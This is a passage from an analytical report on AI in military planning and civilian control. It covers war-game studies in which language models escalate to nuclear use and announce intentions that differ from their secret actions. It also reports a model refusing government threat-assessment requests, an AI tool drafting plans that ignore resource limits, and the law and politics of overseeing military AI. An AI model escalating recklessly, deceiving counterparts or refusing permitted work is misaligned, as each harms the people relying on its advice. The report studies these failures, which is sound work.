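In a larger test, also summarised by Elbaum and Panter, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 diplomatic and military scenarios. The models differed widely and were most aggressive when assigned the role of the United States or Britain.

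Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter wanted to know whether users with no technical training could reduce escalation. They ran Rivera's game without an initial conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested each of several changes ten times. With the original settings, the average escalation score per country was 6.37. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced it to 3.96, and a temperature close to zero reduced it to 3.33. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

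Instructions to reflect before acting had more effect. Asking for private thoughts on balancing the country's aims against unwanted reactions lowered the average to 4.61. Asking for thoughts on de-escalation lowered the average to 2.76, 57% below the original. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country per game to none. Over ten games with eight countries each, that is a drop from about six to zero, so chance may explain part of it.

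Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one model and acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well. They do show that the wording of a prompt can change the advice a great deal. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and a minister reading only the recommendation would not have seen any of them. Other wording could presumably make the advice more aggressive just as easily.

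Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

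At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced the other two by escalating moves that GPT-5.2 had made. A few of the paper's footnotes list these two wars as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts repeated statements in the main text. The moves GPT-5.2 had chosen, a final nuclear warning and a large nuclear campaign, were already extreme.

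Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models, and its highest level of escalation was typically nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of its matches and typically went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

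Payne also argues that models identified dangers but did not account for them in their forecasts. In one game, Gemini wrote in its assessment that GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and forecast a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. Earlier false alarms misled Israeli leaders in a similar way in 1973. Payne's other main example is weaker because Gemini's forecast was close to the move GPT-5.2 intended. Gemini wrote that repeated empty threats might hide a real attack, but forecast another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

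### Officers with a planning tool

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two July 2025 exercises in which the US Army War College observed participants using Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI. In at least one of them, Donovan ran GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July the college ran a game about the Pacific for officers learning to serve on a theater army's staff. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers realised this half an hour into play, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan. They attribute the delay partly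 to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears, and partly to automation bias.

In an exercise on 1 July, trainee strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They chose a policy far less aggressive than the one the AI tool, Donovan, first recommended, so they did not always follow its advice. But neither the trainees nor the tool raised the question of Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned but the lead facilitator thought important.

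Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission as evidence that language models cannot produce ideas for which they have no precedent. This seems too strong, because writing about China and the United States often mentions Taiwan, and the model's training data surely covered it. The omission more likely reflects what the students asked and which documents they supplied. The article does not mention anyone asking Donovan what the draft had left out.

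The two authors call their evidence anecdotal. They report no comparison between matched teams with and without the tool, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But they sensibly advise that planners think about a problem before they consult the tool, as the West Point cadets did, and that training show planners where the tool fails.

### What simulated games can show

Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas a planning tool drafts a plan that people can reject, as the trainee strategists partly did. His games and the War College's therefore test different things. A model that escalates when it plays a leader may be more cautious when it advises one, or it may give aggressive advice that a tired staff accepts. Payne's results don't show which is more likely.

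His scenarios also pushed the models towards risk. Some included a warning that a side's opportunity might not come again, and this appeared in Claude's written reasoning as grounds for pressing on. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which probably explains some of the behaviour that Payne attributes to Gemini's personality. Every game ended with a winner. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in office, and no human players played the same scenarios for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those models were older.

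The 95% rate of nuclear use therefore does not estimate what would happen if a real government took a model's advice. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks the models could be useful for running many games to explore how crises develop, once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

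Games are better for finding out what changes a model's output. Researchers can hold a scenario constant while they replace the model, remove a deadline or add a sentence to the instructions. A defence ministry could do the same with its own tool and questions. If small changes regularly reverse the recommendation, that finding applies outside the game too.

Published tests may come too late for a buyer that adopts new models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Payne's paper testing it appeared on 17 February 2026. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, the Pentagon could have deployed the model before the results were public, and might have replaced it soon afterwards. A ministry that changes models this often would need to keep a set of test scenarios and rerun them each time.

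### The case for and against

The simplest argument for these tools is that staffs under time pressure tend to produce too few options. A model can draft twenty variations of a call-up in minutes, and officers can strike out the impossible ones. Most of the twenty will be poor, but the prime minister in the example needed only one workable alternative. Elbaum and Panter add that models can process far more unstructured text than people can and let planners run many more simulated crises.

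A tool could also help officials check a plan's assumptions. Nobody in a minister's office has time to read several hundred pages of deployment orders during a crisis, but the tool could list every paragraph that depends on an ally's permission, a particular bridge or a certain number of days' warning. An official could then read those paragraphs and confirm the assumptions with the staff.

The strongest argument that AI tools help civilian control is that ministers' advisers could query military plans directly, without knowing the military terms or which officer to ask. In October 1962, someone in the White House might have asked such a tool which scheduled flights would pass near Soviet territory that week. The tool could have answered only if the Air Force had loaded its flight schedules into it. The German general staff is unlikely to have put its plan for Liège into a system that the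 chancellor could search. Direct queries therefore help most when leaders have first decided who may see which documents.

One objection is that the advice may become too uniform. If the planning staff, the intelligence agency and the minister's office all use the same model, their agreement adds little evidence, just as the matching displays at the American command posts did in November 1979. A low temperature setting makes repeated answers more alike, which can make a repeated mistake look like certainty.

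Using several models would help, because their advice differs. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons against each other and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns in a different scenario and never went beyond nuclear signalling. For the same reason, changing suppliers could alter the advice. In March 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered a six-month phase-out of Claude. Staffs could easily treat such a replacement as a routine software update, even though it might make the drafts more or less aggressive.

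False confidence is harder to guard against. Elbaum and Panter note that language models invent facts and leave out important ones. A minister who asks about trains may get a fluent answer that no document supports, and is less likely than a railway officer to notice. Caveats in the text offer little protection. In one of Payne's games, Claude acknowledged in its assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and in the same turn moved to a strategic nuclear threat. A reader might take such a caveat to mean that the recommendation already allowed for the risk. It is safer to ask for the page that supports each important claim and have a person read it.

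Haste may be the most serious danger in a crisis. A tool that saves the staff four hours gives leaders four more hours to question the plan, unless they decide four hours sooner. Hegseth's memorandum emphasizes speed, which encourages an earlier decision. Payne's games also suggest that mentioning a deadline can make a model's choices more extreme. The officer in the example asked for options by six o'clock, perhaps only because a meeting was due then. The staff could run the request again without the deadline and show the prime minister both answers. If the tool recommends a full call-up only when given the deadline, the prime minister should ask whether the deadline is real before giving the order.

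## Legal and institutional powers over military AI

It takes legal power to forbid the staff to use a planning tool, make its supplier explain how it ranks options, or refuse to pay for it, though a prime minister needs no special legal power to ask whether a deadline is real. In the United States, the president, the defense secretary, Congress and the courts each hold some of these powers, and the companies that build the software hold others by contract. Most of these powers take months or years to have an effect. A president can have a program switched off within minutes, but must first learn that the staff is using it.

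### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in war is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. This review applies to weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Toh 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*).

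Maven does not meet this definition, because a person still chooses the target. The directive's rules on design and testing apply to decision support built into a weapon, such as a sight that highlights possible targets for a gunner, but the senior review usually does not. A staff platform that draws up target lists for many weapons is not a weapon system. People had approved the site where missiles hit the school at Minab, so the directive did not require any senior official to examine how the site had got onto the list.

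This boundary suits the directive's purpose of preventing weapons from starting unintended attacks. Extending the senior review to every program that sorts intelligence would overwhelm the reviewers. They could probably cope with an extension limited to software that ranks targets or recommends strikes.

The defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Civilians could therefore change this rule during a crisis, though they would be more likely to loosen it than tighten it. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports on a Senate hearing in May 2026 at which both sides called the directive outdated. Joni Ernst, the Republican chairing the hearing, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions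 at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers, from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and expected the policy to change more often.

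One example Michael gave was a space-based interceptor that would hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. No president could approve such a shot in time. Civilians would have to set the conditions for firing beforehand, which amounts to predelegation to a machine. To set them well, they would need to know how often the system mistakes something else for a missile.

### Testing and civilian protection

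Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying weapons would check whether they work in realistic conditions. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress can reject the funding cut when it passes the budget.

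Testers need the exact version of the software that the forces will use, and data like those it will process in war. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for testing, and nobody can run such tests in the middle of a crisis. The results could still help a leader during one if someone had already summarized on a page how often the tool is wrong and in which situations.

The civilian-protection offices were meant to work closer to the decision. Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre into law in late 2022, but Hegseth later removed most of the people doing this work across the department. A law that requires an office to exist achieves little if the secretary can leave it nearly empty and commanders can plan without it, as Central Command did before the strikes on Iran. Congress could instead require that a civilian-protection specialist see each target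 list before approval. Commanders would object to the delay, with good reason in the case of mobile missile launchers, but strikes on fixed sites can usually wait a few hours.

### Consent to war

The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or at most 90, unless Congress has authorised the operation. Presidents have often disputed that the withdrawal deadline is binding. In the war with Iran, a report filed on time would still have reached Congress after the first day's strikes. Because the deadlines are fixed, faster targeting means that more of a war is over before they pass.

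British governments decide on war under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name, and no statute requires a parliamentary vote. Since the Iraq war of 2003, a convention has developed that the House of Commons should debate military action first, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the Commons voted 285 to 272 against the principle of striking Syria, and David Cameron gave up the idea. In April 2018 Theresa May joined air strikes on Syria without a vote and explained the decision to the Commons afterwards. The convention is weakest in a fast crisis because the prime minister decides what counts as an emergency.

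Germany has the strictest rule of the three countries. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must consent before the government sends soldiers on armed missions abroad, and an act of 2005 sets out the procedure. In imminent danger the government may act first, but it must then seek consent without delay. The Bundestag can end the mission by refusing consent, and it can also withdraw consent later.

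When the German government asks parliament to consent to a military mission, its request must state the mission's purpose, area and legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, and the likely duration and cost. The request does not have to list the software that helped draft the intelligence assessment or will help choose targets. British and American law do not require this either when a government takes a case for war to the legislature. Such a duty would be easiest to add in Germany, because the government already submits a written request with prescribed contents. Legislators would then know to ask how far a claim that an attack was coming relied on a model's estimate.

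### Spending

Congress can also end or limit a war by refusing to fund it. This takes little technical knowledge, but it works slowly. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, almost nine months after the first strikes on Iran, some Democrats wanted to add a provision ending the war to the bill that would keep the government open after 11 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that by early December they were pressing for a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran that would still allow self-defence. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that they will still face a 60-vote threshold in the Senate and a Republican president.

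The same power determines how fast the armed forces can buy autonomous weapons and computing. The administration requested $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a special procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that appropriators in the House, then under Republican control, called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators offered the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget. In early December the reconciliation bill had apparently reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. If it fails, Congress will have limited the group to a fraction of the requested money without voting on any rule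 about autonomy.

Congress can reduce the number of drones by cutting the budget, but to have the remaining ones checked more carefully, it attaches conditions. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds many reporting duties in the Senate's draft defence bill, and limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These limits may seem trivial beside a trillion-dollar budget, but they penalise the official who failed to send the report.

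### The defence acts of 2026 and 2027

Congress sets most of its rules for the armed forces in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Trump signed the act for the 2026 fiscal year in December 2025. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, and to give the weapons covered, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Toh calls this a small but critical step. The section does not require the Pentagon to report systems that the directive never covered, which include most decision support.

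Two other sections cover more of decision support because they apply to intelligence agencies. Section 6602 requires the heads of these agencies to track how well their AI performs, including whether it is effective, safe and lawful. Section 6603 requires standards for testing models that are also available to the public. These agencies include the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so a statute covers part of the process of turning satellite images into target lists. But words such as "efficacy" and "safety" let each agency decide what to measure. Toh finds the framework thin compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which called for cost-benefit assessments, independent reviewers and protection for whistleblowers. That guidance also let agencies waive its safeguards, and its future under Trump is uncertain.

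The act also deals with dependence on suppliers. Under section 1654, the Pentagon may not buy missile interception as a subscription, and only federal employees or members of the armed forces may decide to fire at an incoming threat. Toh reads this as a rebuff to companies that hoped to own parts of the planned Golden Dome missile shield and charge for its use. No similar rule covers targeting software. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, so the Army has less reason to develop its own knowledge of how such systems work. Section 6602 requires the intelligence agencies to write model contract terms that would reduce this dependence, but not to use them. Section 1513 calls for a framework against security risks such as tampering with training data.

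In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more ambitious text for the 2027 act, by 18 votes to 9 according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. They encourage the armed forces to use autonomous weapons widely and would turn the existing review process from Pentagon policy into law, so that a future defense secretary could not drop it on their own.

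The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, and the committee tries to specify what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to select targets. A separate repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

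The records could be the most useful part for civilian oversight. An investigator could use them to find out in days where a wrong target came from, and a defence secretary deciding whether to continue a campaign could learn which other targets came from the same source. The records would not have corrected the entry for Minab before the strike, since a system can accurately record that it relied on a false database entry. How much the duty matters for decision support will also depend on which systems the final law covers.

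The incident repository resembles civil aviation's reporting schemes, in which pilots and controllers report near misses as well as crashes. Scott Sagan found that American units tended to hide near misses in 1962. A repository will collect few of them if a report can end an officer's career or a supplier's contract, so those who report would need some protection. The House committee's bill contains a similar programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for putting new models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

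The Senate text would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The prohibition is the only rule in the text that would apply directly in the shortest crises, and a president needs no technical information to comply with it. But it covers only the final decision, not the assessments behind it. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

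None of this was law in early December 2026, and negotiators could still drop or weaken any of the AI provisions. The House had passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the bill as in the final stretch of negotiations, and party leaders were reportedly thinking of combining it with the government funding bill.

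### Getting answers from the Pentagon and its suppliers

All these powers depend on information that the Pentagon or a company holds. In 2026, members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon to ask about its use of AI in targeting and received no reply. A letter does not compel a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The majority party controls that power, and the Democrats were then in the minority.

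The White House has prepared for the change in January. Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that in November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to seek approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. On 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. A company that fails to comply could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding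 to Congress* (2026).

The administration argues that some congressional leaders were harassing private companies to get around executive privilege, which presidents of both parties have long claimed. It also says that uncoordinated replies lead to duplicate legal disputes. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". The order does not forbid every disclosure, but the duty to notify applies even when the information is not privileged, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* notes. No court has yet ruled on the order.

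The order matters for AI because the supplier often knows things about a system that the Pentagon does not, such as what changed in the latest version or which errors other customers have reported. If a committee asks Palantir how Maven produced its recommendations for the first day in Iran, the company will have to tell the White House about the request. Lawyers cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* point out that officials have no deadline for reviewing such a request. Congress can still subpoena a company and hold it in contempt, so a supplier could face punishment from either Congress or the White House for obeying the other.

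It is also unclear whether the order covers requests from the Government Accountability Office, whose auditors once examined NORAD's warning computers for Congress. Such audits are slow, but they are one of the few ways legislators can get a technical account of a military system from someone who neither built nor uses it. If suppliers wait for the White House before answering auditors, Congress will know less about these tools when the next crisis begins.

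### May a supplier set limits?

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, went to court over who decides what a model may do in war. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

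Negotiations collapsed just before the war with Iran. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, a label that had usually been applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation affects more than the department's own business with Anthropic, because it also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under a statute that defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute behind that designation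 is broader, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), because it covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology.

The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not its motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

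Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling extends a law against hostile foreign actors so that it could reach every government contractor, and that the company had no chance to respond before the designation (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the appeals ruling and Lin's ruling both stood.

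The Pentagon's position has a clear basis in civilian control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and civilian leaders have, in Feaver's phrase, a right to be wrong. Michael raised a practical objection on CNBC in November, asking who supplies the department if not weapons developers. He also described the restrictions as broader than Anthropic does. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said they rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

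Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. A manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails. If it keeps quiet and sells the product anyway, the customer's leaders are worse informed than if it had refused. But a manufacturer can warn a government without holding a veto, which would leave the decision with people whom voters can dismiss.

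Much of this disagreement is about limits both sides knew about in advance. If a contract rules out autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy another model for that purpose or do without. That becomes harder when only a few companies can build such models, since a limit they all shared would work almost like a law nobody had voted for. But if the government can blacklist any supplier that states a limit, other companies have a reason to hide their doubts about their own products.

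The Pentagon has a stronger case when it objects to unexpected refusals. PJ Media reports that, according to the appeals record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed a version for national security work, Claude Gov, to handle more of these requests. In the first hour of a crisis, an analyst could be surprised by their own side's software refusing to summarise a threat. Testing with realistic requests would reveal many such refusals, and a contract could require the supplier to announce changes before they take effect. Without that requirement, a supplier that runs a model on its own computers could change or withdraw it within hours, faster than Congress could use almost any of its powers. Pentagon officials did not claim that Anthropic had secretly tampered with Claude.

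OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. In July it published a set of principles. A government can learn from such principles what a supplier is likely to resist, but the supplier can rewrite them, so a defence ministry that wants to rely on them should put them in the contract.

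Congress could settle much of the argument, since it is elected just as the president is. The Senate committee's text largely endorses autonomous weapons and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. If that text became law, elected representatives would have decided against one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons. The company could still decline to sell for that use, but it could no longer say it was setting a limit because Congress had not addressed the issue.

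Neither side could act quickly. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, because its staffs already depended on it. In November Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

### Agreements between governments

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It is a political commitment without inspections, so neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. Like the Senate's proposed ban, the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

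Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They set the convention's review conference in November 2026 as the deadline for their experts to report on the elements of a possible agreement. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a new treaty. Like Directive 3000.09, the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Even a strict agreement on such weapons would leave a government free to let software draw up its target lists if a person approved them.

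## Whether plan reviews and war games reduce surprise

Most legal powers over military AI take months to use, so leaders who want to avoid surprises have to prepare before a crisis begins. They can review their staffs' plans, play out a crisis in a war game, or train analysts to make better forecasts. Governments did all three long before machine learning, and some of those earlier attempts are well documented. Each attempt can be judged by whether it changed a plan, an order or at least what a leader knew, and by whether the change concerned the adversary or the government's own forces.

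### Kennedy and the nuclear war plan

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy became president, Dwight Eisenhower showed him how a president would direct the government in an emergency. Eisenhower had just called for helicopters as a trial, and they arrived in exactly five minutes, according to a note by his aide General Andrew Goodpaster (National Security Archive, *Memorandum for Record*, 1961). Goodpaster then went through the emergency satchel, now known as the football. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that one of the books Goodpaster showed Kennedy contained the instructions for predelegation, commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

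Eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, sent Kennedy a memorandum that the Office of the Historian's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* lists as "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review". Bundy warned that an officer who faced a major Soviet attack and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Eisenhower's staff had in a sense already told Kennedy this during the handover, but a few minutes with a book allowed little review.

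Kennedy does not seem to have withdrawn the authorisations. In June 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, which made unauthorised use harder but left the existing authority in place. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968. Bundy's memorandum apparently did more to inform the president than to restrict commanders. That still reduces surprise about one's own side, because a president who knows of such an arrangement and accepts it will not discover it in a crisis.

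The war plan changed more. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962, or SIOP-62, combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force and the Navy in one attack. With enough warning, they would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, whether or not China had joined the war. Kennedy heard a briefing on the plan on 13 September 1961. In the briefing text, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it the "optimum employment" of the atomic forces. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Kennedy that carrying out only part of it would involve grave risks, much as Dobrorolsky had told Sazonov in 1914.

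Unlike Sazonov, Kennedy had someone to help him question the plan. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, had joined Bundy's staff that summer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's internal *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) described him as a presumably temporary adviser who was "said to have considerable status and influence". Kaysen argued that SIOP-62 rested on ideas that might not fit the Berlin crisis then under way. His alternative, which *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarises for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, was a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. The proposal was frightening and Kennedy never used it, but it gave him a second opinion on what was possible, which Wilhelm II had lacked on 1 August 1914.

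On 19 September Kennedy had Taylor send the chiefs questions for General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* lists as one of the plan's alleged weaknesses that officers could hardly leave out planned targets without "dangerous confusion". The National Security Archive thinks the questions reflected the worries of Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara.

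The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in the summer of 1962. The president could now order an attack on Soviet nuclear forces without also attacking cities, and could leave out China. The September briefing was only one cause of this change. McNamara had visited the planners in February 1961, and his staff had begun rewriting the planners' guidance that spring.

Kennedy still had gaps in his knowledge. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes an August 1962 memorandum by his naval aide, who recalled Lemnitzer telling Kennedy that he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department. According to the aide, Lemnitzer said that Kennedy's satchel therefore lacked certain information, which censors have deleted from the text. On 22 October 1962 Kennedy had to ask what the European Defense Plan was. He had reviewed the central war plan closely, but apparently not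 the regional plan that governed the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

SIOP-63 did not settle the question of nuclear options, and Richard Nixon's government was still looking for smaller ones from 1969 to 1974 (Burr, 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*).

### Checking the targets

The planners did not always follow new presidential guidance. They worked in Nebraska, far from senior civilians, and Burr finds that nobody in Washington checked whether their plans matched presidential aims. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan both issued guidance on limited strikes and on sparing cities, but the staff drew up the plans without reference to it. If either president had ordered a limited strike in a crisis, he might have found nothing in the plan like what he had asked for.

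The guidance also changed form several times on its way to the planners. GAO's *Strategic Weapons*, a congressional audit, reports that the defense secretary set the planning assumptions and attack options, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then specified how much damage each kind of target should suffer, and the planners assigned weapons last. Even if everyone faithfully followed the guidance they received, the result could still be something no president had wanted.

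During the Reagan administration, two young Pentagon officials, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, examined the nuclear war plan. Klinger drew a fifty-mile circle around Moscow on a map and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it, many of them more powerful than a megaton, according to a book review by the Carnegie Endowment (2020). The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* gives one reason for the high number. A single weapon could have destroyed a factory, a railway yard and the defence ministry in Moscow, but the planners assigned separate weapons to each target. They also required high confidence of destroying every target, so they added extra weapons. One missile-defence site had 69 warheads assigned to it, according to the Arms Control Association.

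These figures all come from one book, Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020), so the three reviewers who repeat them add no independent support. Burr notes that the documentary record remains classified.

*U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, a contemporary Los Angeles Times report, gives some support to the general picture. From 1989 to 1991, a small team of senior Pentagon civilians reviewed the whole target list. According to the report, they removed well over 1,000 of about 8,500 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 of those removed were in Eastern Europe, where the revolutions of 1989 had made the old list obsolete. Others had been doubtful from the start, such as reserve airstrips and empty command posts. The team also relaxed rules that had assigned four or more weapons to one target.

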